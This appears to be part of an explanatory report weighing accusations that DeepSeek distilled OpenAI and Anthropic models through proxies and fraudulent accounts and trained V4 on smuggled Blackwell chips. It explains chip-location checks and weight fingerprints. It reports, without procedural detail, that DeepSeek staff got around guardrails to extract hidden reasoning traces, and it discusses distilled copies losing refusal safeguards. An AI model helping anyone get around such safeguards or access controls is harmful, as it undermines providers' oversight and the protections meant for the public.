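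Microsoft and OpenAI had already blocked the accounts, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*. They apparently did so months before the accusation became public, so if DeepSeek lost access to OpenAI's models then, the publicity did not cause it.

### OpenAI's letter and memo to the committee

The Select Committee's April 2025 report quoted a letter in which OpenAI said an internal review had found that DeepSeek employees "circumvented guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs". OpenAI does not normally show users its reasoning models' full reasoning traces, so a distiller who obtained them would have data that ordinary customers could not buy. OpenAI also said that R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled those of its own models, and that DeepSeek employees had used OpenAI models to grade answers and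 to filter and rewrite training data.

A developer can also use a rival's model as a teacher that only scores the answers the student model writes. The student can improve a great deal without imitating the teacher's prose, so a test for resemblance between the two models' outputs could miss this kind of training completely.

In the quoted passage, OpenAI did not explain how it had identified the employees, how many outputs they took or when they took them. The committee gave no source for its claim about aliases and dozens of accounts, but CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* attributes the claim to the industry leaders the committee met.

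On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, OpenAI said it had found accounts associated with DeepSeek employees that reached its models through intermediaries, which hid where the requests came from. OpenAI said the employees had also written code to collect outputs automatically, and it pointed to networks of unauthorised resellers. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to the same committee, quotes OpenAI as also having seen similar behaviour from "several major Chinese LLM providers" and some university laboratories.

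The memo described methods more specifically than the letter had, but in the passages quoted by the press and later witnesses, OpenAI gave no count of accounts or outputs and did not say how it knew whose accounts they were. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reported that OpenAI declined to comment further and that DeepSeek did not immediately respond. Moolenaar was again less cautious than OpenAI. He said that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", whereas OpenAI had described conduct by DeepSeek's employees and had not shown how much of any model resulted from it.

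Google published a report on the same day about attempts to copy its Gemini models. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) notes that Google attributed the attempts to companies and researchers "all over the world" without naming any. Google's report supports OpenAI's claim that such copying is common but adds no evidence against DeepSeek.

A year after it first publicly accused DeepSeek of distillation, OpenAI acknowledged that the practice had continued and become more sophisticated despite its efforts to stop it. If OpenAI is right, closing accounts and publicizing the accusation did not end the distillation, and DeepSeek may have responded mainly by hiding it better.

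### Anthropic's figures

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. An exchange is presumably one prompt and its response. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so by its account the developers had broken its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

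| Developer | Exchanges | Share of total | What the prompts targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 78.5% | Programming and use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 20.5% | Reasoning, tool use, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |

The shares are approximate, because Anthropic gave only minimum figures. DeepSeek's is

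$$\frac{150{,}000}{150{,}000 + 3{,}400{,}000 + 13{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

Anthropic nevertheless discussed DeepSeek first. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open-weight model Olmo 3, suggests in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that it did so because DeepSeek is the Chinese developer Americans have heard of.

The average is roughly 690 exchanges per account, which a single busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic therefore looked for coordination between accounts. It said that DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Many of the prompts were unusual too. Some asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which would produce reasoning traces for training. Others asked Claude to score answers against a rubric, or to rewrite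 questions about dissidents and party leaders into versions acceptable to censors. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted the rewritten questions to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

Anthropic connected the accounts to each company using internet addresses, technical data attached to requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same users. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to "specific researchers at the lab". That claim is much stronger than Microsoft's belief that some people "may be linked" to DeepSeek.

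Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only a description of the evidence. It named no researchers, released no logs, gave only an approximation of its one sample prompt, and did not say how many of the 24,000 accounts it attributed to each of the three companies. It said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, who could presumably check some of its claims. Outside readers cannot check the details, so they have to take the attribution on trust. There are reasonable grounds for doing so, since the details are specific and a false accusation against identifiable researchers would be embarrassing.

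Anthropic also didn't date DeepSeek's activity. R1 was already a year old when Anthropic published its post, which doesn't connect Claude to R1. The post supports the view that DeepSeek distils American models, but it doesn't corroborate OpenAI's specific claim about how DeepSeek made R1.

### What 150,000 exchanges could do

Whether 150,000 exchanges is a lot depends on the stage of training. In its R1 paper of January 2025, DeepSeek described fine-tuning smaller open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 samples, most of them generated with R1. It reported that these models became much better at mathematics and programming without further reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and gets a reward for success). If every exchange with Claude had produced one usable sample, DeepSeek would have had almost a fifth as many samples as it used for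 that fine-tuning.

Pre-training needs far more text than DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would provide. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for Moonshot and MiniMax, and at that length DeepSeek's exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. DeepSeek's exchanges may well have been shorter, since a grade takes fewer tokens than a long programming session.

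| Training data | Size | DeepSeek's Claude exchanges, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Samples for the smaller R1-style models | About 800,000 samples | 19% |
| Olmo 3 fine-tuning set | 20 billion tokens | 7.5–19% |
| V3 pre-training | 14.8 trillion tokens | 0.01–0.025% |

A set of examples too small to have much effect in pre-training can noticeably change a model in fine-tuning. In pre-training, each adjustment to the model's parameters reflects the average error over a large batch, and material that makes up one token in several thousand barely affects that average. In fine-tuning, the developer uses only a small, chosen set of examples, so nearly every adjustment pushes the model towards the behaviour in those examples. They only need to teach the model how to use knowledge it already has. For instance, a model that already knows algebra can learn to work in steps and check the result.

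The 19% in the first row is probably too high, because DeepSeek's 800,000 samples were those left after it discarded bad ones, while Anthropic counted raw exchanges, including those in which Claude only graded answers. Lambert considers 150,000 samples barely enough for a substantial experiment and expects a "negligible" effect on DeepSeek's next major model. He suspects that a small team did the work without much of the company knowing. His assessment seems right for the traffic Anthropic counted, but he points out that nobody knows how much Anthropic missed, or how much DeepSeek took from other American models. He estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, which he thinks could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

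There is no comparable count for OpenAI's models and R1. Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks DeepSeek probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples. He cites the R1 paper, which describes a starting set of thousands of examples but does not say that OpenAI's models wrote them, so his estimate of the size does not establish where the examples came from.

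### What DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees

DeepSeek addressed OpenAI's allegation in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper along with the correspondence between its authors and referees. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a *Nature* news story reprinted by Scientific American, reports that DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They conceded that V3, R1's base model, had trained on web pages and would have absorbed any AI-generated text already there. That would include ChatGPT answers that people had posted online.

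DeepSeek also disclosed R1's cost for the first time, saying that it had spent $294,000 turning V3 into R1, on top of the roughly $6 million for V3, and had mainly used Nvidia H800s. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* gives the number of chips as 512. At the $2 per GPU hour that DeepSeek had assumed for V3, $294,000 would pay for 147,000 hours, or about 12 days on 512 chips. Like the V3 figure, the $294,000 presumably excludes most of the cost of developing the method.

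OpenAI had told the committee that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models to extract reasoning, grade answers, and filter and transform data. The denial of copying reasoning examples does not cover grading or filtering. It also came before OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's post, so it was not a response to either.

DeepSeek did not publish its training data, and the referees could not check the denial against it. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, said he could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had not trained R1 on OpenAI examples. He found it plausible that DeepSeek hadn't needed them, because other laboratories had tried its method and got good results. Huan Sun of Ohio State University, who was not a referee, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

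The original paper also supports Tunstall's argument. It describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the V3 base using reinforcement learning alone, with no starting set of reasoning examples. The model learned to reason, though its writing was hard to read. This shows that a developer can get strong reasoning without fine-tuning on a rival's traces, but DeepSeek could still have used them for R1, where good examples would have saved time and made the output tidier.

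### What outsiders can test

People without access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's records can only look for traces in DeepSeek's models. The best-known trace is that V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. This is poor evidence, though Mahmood treats it as a sign of how "substantial" the distillation was. V3 could have picked up the name, like any other ChatGPT phrase, from chatbot conversations posted online, and a deliberate distiller could easily delete every sentence containing it.

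*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) describes a more systematic version of this test. The researchers used adversarial prompts to get models to contradict themselves about their identity, and separately measured how closely the models' responses resembled each other. They concluded that most of the models showed "high degrees of distillation", with Claude, Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao among the exceptions. Doubao is Chinese, so the results did not divide simply by nationality.

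They also found stronger signs of distillation in base models than in models with further training. Web contamination could produce this pattern, because a base model has had little training beyond pre-training. But fine-tuning also teaches a model its own name, which would hide signs of distillation in the finished version. The researchers also acknowledged that some of their prompts invited the model to play a role, so a model that claimed to be another may only have been following the prompt.

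Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, avoided names and looked at habits. They gave 18 models from eight developers the same customer-service tasks, 50 each for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and recorded which software tools each model called. They compared the results with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its reasoning mode. Two competent models will always agree to some extent, because nobody can cancel a flight without calling the cancellation tool. The researchers therefore separated out the tools that every successful model had used:

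$$\text{Mandatory}_t = \bigcap_{M \in S_t} \text{Tools}(M, t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of models that completed task $t$, and $\text{Tools}(M, t)$ is the set of tools that model $M$ used for it. The other tools were optional, such as looking up a reservation again before cancelling it, so agreement on them is more revealing. The researchers averaged this measure with two others, one for habits such as checking a change after making it and one for how a model reuses earlier results. They also had a Gemini model rate the similarity of the wording from 1 to 5.

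| Model | Developer | Similarity of tool use to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Similarity of wording (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 83.0% | 3.85 |
| Kimi-K2 (reasoning mode) | Moonshot AI | 82.7% | 3.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 79.5% | 3.15 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 78.6% | 3.05 |
| V3.1 (reasoning mode) | DeepSeek | 77.6% | 3.19 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 76.1% | 2.70 |

Moonshot's model resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its tool use almost as closely as another Claude model did, and tool use is one of the abilities Anthropic accused Moonshot of targeting. DeepSeek's R1 was less like Claude than GPT-4.1 was, and nobody has accused OpenAI of distilling Claude to make GPT-4.1. On this evidence, DeepSeek's models do not especially resemble Claude, although V3.1 scored somewhat higher on wording (3.40) with its reasoning mode off. The DeepSeek models in the study also came out before Claude Sonnet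 4.5, so any Claude influence must have come from an earlier version. The study did not include MiniMax, which had by far the most exchanges.

Yang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they distilled a model from a known teacher. By their tool-use measure, the student became more similar to its teacher and less similar to an unrelated model, while by older measures it became more similar to both. The tool-use measure can therefore probably detect distillation when it is strong enough, but it doesn't show how the distillation happened. Accidental contamination is less likely here because web pages contain fewer records of AI agents using tools than of ordinary chatbot conversations, but a developer might have used a public dataset or distilled a third model that had itself learned from Claude.

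### Competitors, copyright and lost safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic had an interest in being believed, because DeepSeek gives away models that compete with the ones they sell. Anthropic also wants strict chip controls and used its post to argue for them. Sceptics had taken DeepSeek's success as proof that a clever developer could get around the controls. Anthropic replied that this success depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips.

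That last claim is only partly convincing. When a Chinese developer queries Claude, the heavy computation happens on hardware that Anthropic owns or rents. Lambert describes distillation as a way for developers with money but too few chips to get more computing power, and says it is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of GPUs. But the developer still needs its own chips to train on Claude's answers.

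The accusers' motives matter more than usual here because readers can't see the records and have to rely on the accusers' descriptions of them. Even so, those motives don't settle whether the accusations are true.

Many people also thought that the accusers had no right to complain. 404 Media made the point in a January 2025 headline, *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole*, and Anthropic got a similar reception a year later. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training. Anthropic also faced a separate case over scraping Reddit. Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", although according to Mahmood, Musk's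 own company, xAI, had also accused Chinese companies of distilling its models. According to a memo from Fudan University in Shanghai, Americans were trying to keep access to AI, and the competitive order around it, "aligned with America's own interests".

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other models itself, makes a more technical version of this objection. American developers pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, then train models on the results. The researcher calls this distilling from humans and sees no fundamental difference between it and Chinese developers learning from American models. But the experts agree to the work and are paid for it. The writers whose books Anthropic downloaded are a closer parallel because, like the American developers, they did not consent.

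Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* offers the fullest reply to the charge of double standards. It argues that the Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to get past access restrictions, that authors can sue American companies in American courts, and that the US government has a security interest that does not depend on whether OpenAI and Anthropic behaved well. The point about courts is a good one, because authors did sue and won a large settlement, while an American company would find it much harder to collect damages from a developer in Hangzhou. The security interest persuaded the White House, which later adopted the distillation charge.

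OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse help with things like biological weapons, and they based much of their security case on the argument that a distilled copy is likely to lose this restraint. This is plausible because a developer who wants programming skill sends programming prompts, so the student model's training data contains few refusals from which it could learn when to refuse. If the developer then releases the model's weights, anyone can use it without Anthropic's monitoring.

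The argument proves less about distillation than the companies suggest, because developers can release a capable model with weak safeguards whether or not it learned from Claude, and they can add safeguards to a distilled model. The important factor is how much more capable distillation makes the model. Anthropic listed no prompts from DeepSeek about weapons or cyberattacks.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

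In April 2026, Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee that there was "strong evidence" that Chinese companies distil American models (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She thought that they gain at least some benefit, but that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they could follow American companies so closely. Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip parts of training, mainly the production of training data.

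The Zyphra researcher's *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* is more dismissive. It concludes that losing access to American models would not hold Chinese developers back very much, because of how developers now train reasoning models. Distilled examples give a model a starting point, often called a "cold start", but most of the improvement then comes from reinforcement learning on problems that a program can mark. This works best on the model's own attempts, so a stockpile of Claude's answers is little use at that stage. A developer without a cold start could sample many attempts from its own model, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on those, though this would take extra computing power.

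This may underrate what Anthropic described. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which could extend reinforcement learning to tasks that a simple program can't grade, such as essay writing. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek did this during a live training run, because its access was spread over so many accounts. DeepSeek could still have used the grades to choose examples or to train its own grader.

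Mahmood takes the opposite view, that Chinese AI development is "largely founded on" distillation. His main evidence is that the best Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind the best American ones since 2023. He argues that copying would naturally produce such a steady gap and that independent innovation would be unlikely to. But Chinese developers also read American research, hire from the same pool of talent, and have had fewer good chips throughout, so one might expect a steady gap even without distillation. Mahmood says in the same testimony that it is "hard to estimate" how much distillation speeds up Chinese developers.

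None of these writers estimates what percentage of the Chinese models' performance comes from distillation, and it's hard to see how they could. A clean experiment would be to train the same model with and without the American models' outputs, but only the Chinese developers know which outputs to leave out. A cruder test would be to cut off their access and see whether the gap between American and Chinese models widened. Anthropic's experience suggests this would be difficult, since new accounts kept replacing the ones it banned.

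## The reports that DeepSeek trained on smuggled Blackwell chips

The Select Committee's count of DeepSeek's chips covered A100s and Hopper chips, most of which DeepSeek could have obtained lawfully. On 10 December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, made a more serious accusation, that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips smuggled into China. DeepSeek could not have stocked up on Blackwells before a ban, as it could have with H800s, because exporters have always needed a licence to send them to China.

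The Information cited six unnamed people "with knowledge of the matter". They said the servers first went to data centres in countries that are allowed to buy them, then were taken apart and sent to China in pieces. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) adds that the installations passed an on-site inspection by companies that develop server equipment before they were dismantled.

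If each of The Information's six sources learned of the scheme separately, together they are much stronger evidence than a single source would be. The editors presumably know whether the sources did, but readers don't, and people in the same trade may well have heard the story from each other.

DeepSeek did have a motive to use smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* cites a 2 December paper in which DeepSeek said it would close a gap with Google's Gemini 3 Pro by "scaling up the pre-training compute". It also cites reports from August that DeepSeek returned to Nvidia hardware after Huawei's chips failed at its training work. But DeepSeek could also have met its need for compute by renting chips abroad.

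### Nvidia's reply, and Huang's a year later

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it hadn't "seen any substantiation or received tips" of data centres built to deceive it, then dismantled and rebuilt elsewhere. It called such smuggling "far-fetched" and said it would pursue any tip. Nvidia disputed the alleged smuggling method but did not say that DeepSeek had no Blackwell chips, and it probably had no way of knowing.

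Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a different answer to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he acknowledged publicly for the first time that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He also described Nvidia's concerns about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. In 2024, he had learned that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Nvidia later learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres, and put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025.

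Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a large customer under investigation for diverting chips, six months before it called the smuggling story far-fetched. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He did not mention DeepSeek.

### How a location check works

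In December 2025, the month of The Information's story, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. The story probably didn't prompt the tool, because members of Congress had already introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced AI chips, in May 2025. Nvidia left the tool optional for almost a year, then announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require it for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. By then Nvidia was facing Senate questions about Megaspeed, which are a likelier reason for the change than a year-old story about DeepSeek.

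Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared several ways of locating chips in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026. They favoured a system based on "pings", with physical inspections to follow up its leads. In a typical design, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay $t$ limits the distance $d$ between the chip and the landmark:

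$$d \le \frac{v \times t}{2}$$

Here $v$ is the speed of the signal, about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. Suppose a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur answers a landmark there within 5 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 500 km away. Mainland China is about 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Using several landmarks narrows the area further.

The check gives only a maximum distance. A congested network makes a chip look farther away than it is, so a slow reply doesn't prove that anyone has moved it. Near a border, even a fast reply may not show which country the chip is in. The check also depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could answer from a machine near the landmark.

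One possible safeguard is to identify the chip by its physical behaviour as well as its key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) tests this idea with 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each on 24 rented H200s. Runs on the same chip generally resembled each other more than they resembled runs on other chips, but occasionally they differed considerably.

Regulators could repeat a location check every day, a clear advantage over an inspection against the scheme that The Information described. But smugglers could keep the chips offline. The regulator would then get no response, which might also be due to a power cut or a broken server, so somebody would have to visit. CSET expects location checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns of "significant shortcomings" that it thinks have had too little attention.

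No location check can tell who is using a chip. If DeepSeek rented Blackwells in Malaysia, every one of them would pass.

Tracking chips may be technically easier than the industry has suggested. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

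### The US official's statement

On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official, speaking anonymously, said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official said the chips were likely at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, and that the United States believed DeepSeek would remove technical signs of the American chips before releasing the model.

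The official declined to say how the US government knew this or how DeepSeek obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment. DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond. The Chinese embassy criticised US export controls in general terms.

Reuters called the statement a "confirmation", which is too strong. The official supported The Information's claims that DeepSeek had Blackwells and that they were in China, but said nothing about the route through other countries, so only The Information's six sources describe it.

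The two reports may share a source. The official could have been one of the six, or the same people could have talked to both the government and The Information. The official could also have started from the published story. In any of these cases, the second report would add little to the first. The location is the best sign that the government had its own information. Tom's Hardware does not mention Inner Mongolia in its account of The Information's story, and a government could locate a data centre with satellite images or intercepted messages. The official's claim about distillation seems less independent. It was that the model had probably learned from American models, which OpenAI had alleged 11 days earlier and Anthropic alleged the same day.

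The official may also have wanted to influence policy. The administration had approved H200 sales to China in the same week as The Information's story, and was still deciding whether DeepSeek could buy any. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the news showed why exporting any AI chips to China was "so dangerous". An official who opposed H200 sales would have had the same reason to publicise the news. But the statement was awkward for the administration, because it meant the controls had failed to stop thousands of Nvidia's best chips.

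DeepSeek left at least one technical sign, but the prediction about such signs was hard to test because the official did not say what they were. The accusation would have fitted a model with no signs as well as a model with many.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two versions, V4-Flash and V4-Pro. It seems to have disclosed less about V4's training than about V3's, for which it gave the chip, the size of the cluster and the number of hours. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November 2026, lists H800s as the disclosed chip for V3 but lists none for either version of V4. Will DePue, the former OpenAI researcher who wrote it, had to estimate how many chips V4 needed.

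Even a disclosure like the one for V3 would not have settled the matter. Whether using a Blackwell is lawful depends mainly on where the chip is, and DeepSeek didn't say in the V3 report where its chips were.

### How a model's weights can reveal a chip

The news mentioned earlier, that six Chinese models carried traces of Blackwell chips, was based on DePue's report. The traces come from just before training, when a developer fills the model's weights with random-looking starting values. A program generates these values from a single number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same values on the same hardware setup.

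A chip fills billions of weights by dividing the work among many threads that run in parallel. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains that the chip uses 2,048 threads for each of its processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. The total number of threads therefore depends on how many cores the chip has.

| Chip | Processor cores | Threads |
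|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H800, H200 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

Each thread has its own list of numbers, fixed by the seed, and the threads take turns. In simplified form, with $T$ threads and weights counted from zero, the value of weight $i$ comes from

$$\text{thread} = i \bmod T, \qquad \text{place in that thread's list} = \lfloor i/T \rfloor + 1$$

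On a Hopper chip, every thread has already supplied one number before weight 280,000 is reached, so that weight gets the second number from thread 9,664. On a B200, the first round is still going, so the same weight gets the first number from thread 280,000. The two chips use the same lists of numbers but put most of the numbers in different places.

Training then changes the weights, which hides most of the pattern. A few weights barely move, such as those for words that never appeared in the training text. Others keep a faint statistical relationship to their starting values. DePue used these remains in four steps:

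1. Try a very large number of combinations of seed and thread count, and generate the starting values that each would produce.
2. Choose the combination that best matches what is left in the published weights.
3. Test it, without adjustment, on other weights from the same model that played no part in the search.
4. For V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3, generate the values on real Blackwell chips and compare them.

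The third step matters because a large enough search will always find something that fits by luck. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations and expected the best accidental match to reach about 8 sigma, meaning 8 standard deviations above the average. A standard approximation for the largest of $N$ random results gives nearly the same answer:

$$\sqrt{2\ln(6 \times 10^{12})} \approx 7.7$$

The strongest results for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, so luck is not a serious explanation.

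| Model | Developer | Released | Blackwell type | Estimated chips used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April 2026 | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 |
| V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June 2026 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 |
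| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | No separate estimate |

The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had said what hardware they used. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Tencent and three other Chinese developers matched Hopper rather than Blackwell, as did DeepSeek's V3. But all the Hopper chips in the first table have the same number of cores, so the method can't show whether DeepSeek used H100s for V3, which was the main uncertainty in the Select Committee's case.

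DePue found that AMD's MI300X, which also needs a US licence for China, could produce the same pattern if it ran with 148 or 152 of its processing units switched on. But AMD and Nvidia chips differ very slightly in how they do one calculation. In V4-Flash, DePue found 377 values where the two would give different results, and the published weights matched Nvidia's version in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, including V4-Pro, but AMD still seems very unlikely for those because a developer would have had to set up an entire cluster in an odd way.

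A larger uncertainty is whether the same kind of chip trained the model. The pattern identifies the chip that created the model's starting values, and DeepSeek could in principle have trained the model on a different machine. Developers normally create the starting values and train on the same cluster, so the pattern is good evidence about training, though Unemployment Labs itself says it is not proof.

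The chip counts are much rougher. DePue estimated each model's total training computation from its active parameters and training tokens, then divided by what one Blackwell could do in the time available. That gives plausible ranges of 250 to 4,500 chips for V4-Flash and 750 to 6,000 for V4-Pro. The Information's "several thousand" is consistent with these ranges, but they are wide enough to fit many other numbers too.

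Now that the method is public, a developer who wants to hide its hardware knows to create the starting values differently. Carnegie and Carson call this kind of drawback an adaptation cost. DeepSeek can't hide V4's hardware this way, because anyone may already have a copy of the weights.

### Smuggled or rented

DePue acknowledges that the trace can't show where the chips were, because a chip fills in the same numbers wherever it is. DeepSeek could plausibly have rented the chips instead of using smuggled ones. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwells, several times the upper estimate for V4-Pro, were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The two versions of V4 also match different types of Blackwell, so DeepSeek apparently had access to at least two kinds of system. It could have rented one and obtained the other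 through diversion.

There is stronger evidence of diversion, but it concerns other companies. In November 2026, Bloomberg reporters found a Blackwell rack listed in loan documents that Chinese companies had filed with regulators, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack, which was at a Shanghai data centre, as security for a loan of 96 million yuan. Using the serial number in the filing, the reporters found in a public warranty database that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built the rack.

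Gigabyte at first refused to say who had bought the rack. Three days later, it said at a press conference that it had shipped the equipment to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Gigabyte Traces Banned Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in Shanghai*, adds that the shipments went to an unnamed customer in late 2025 and that Gigabyte did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai.

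A manufacturer answered a query about a single serial number within three days, and its answer was more useful than Nvidia's response to the claims of The Information's six witnesses. The rack held 72 chips, far fewer than DeepSeek allegedly had, and nothing in Stan's account connects it to DeepSeek. But the case does show that Blackwells could reach China after delivery to a third country, which makes the route The Information described more believable.

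### Grading the evidence

The accusation is both that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips and that the chips were in China, and the two claims should be assessed separately. Unemployment Labs found no report of a licence to export Blackwells to China, so if the chips were there, somebody almost certainly broke US law.

| Type of evidence | What is public | DeepSeek used Blackwells | The chips were in China |
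|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous testimony | Six people, quoted by The Information | Moderate | Moderate |
| Official assertion | One unnamed official, quoted by Reuters, who gave no basis | Moderate, or weak if the sources overlap | Moderate to weak, for the same reason |
| Technical trace | Blackwell patterns in both versions of V4 | Strong | None |
| Seized hardware or court record | Apparently none involving DeepSeek's Blackwells | None | None |

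DeepSeek very probably used Blackwells for V4. The Information reported this four months before the release and 11 months before anyone published technical evidence, which is a reason to trust its six sources more on the points nobody has been able to check. At least some of the chips were somewhat more likely than not in China, since both accounts place them there and no one has publicly identified a foreign data centre that DeepSeek used for V4. A serial number or a rental contract could change that estimate greatly.

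## US decisions to withhold a blacklisting and reopen chip sales

The anonymous briefing on Blackwell chips in February 2026 was not the first that a US official gave Reuters about DeepSeek. In June 2025, a senior State Department official had accused the company of helping China's military and evading export controls. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, which carries the Reuters story, attributes these claims to the official:

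- DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to.
- Procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and of related defence organisations mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times.
- DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s.
- It had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls, and it was seeking remote access to US chips in data centres there.

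The official also alleged that DeepSeek shares user data with Beijing's surveillance agencies. Until then, most of the public allegations against DeepSeek had come from Congress, American companies and the press. Reuters presented the interview as the first report of the US government's own assessment.

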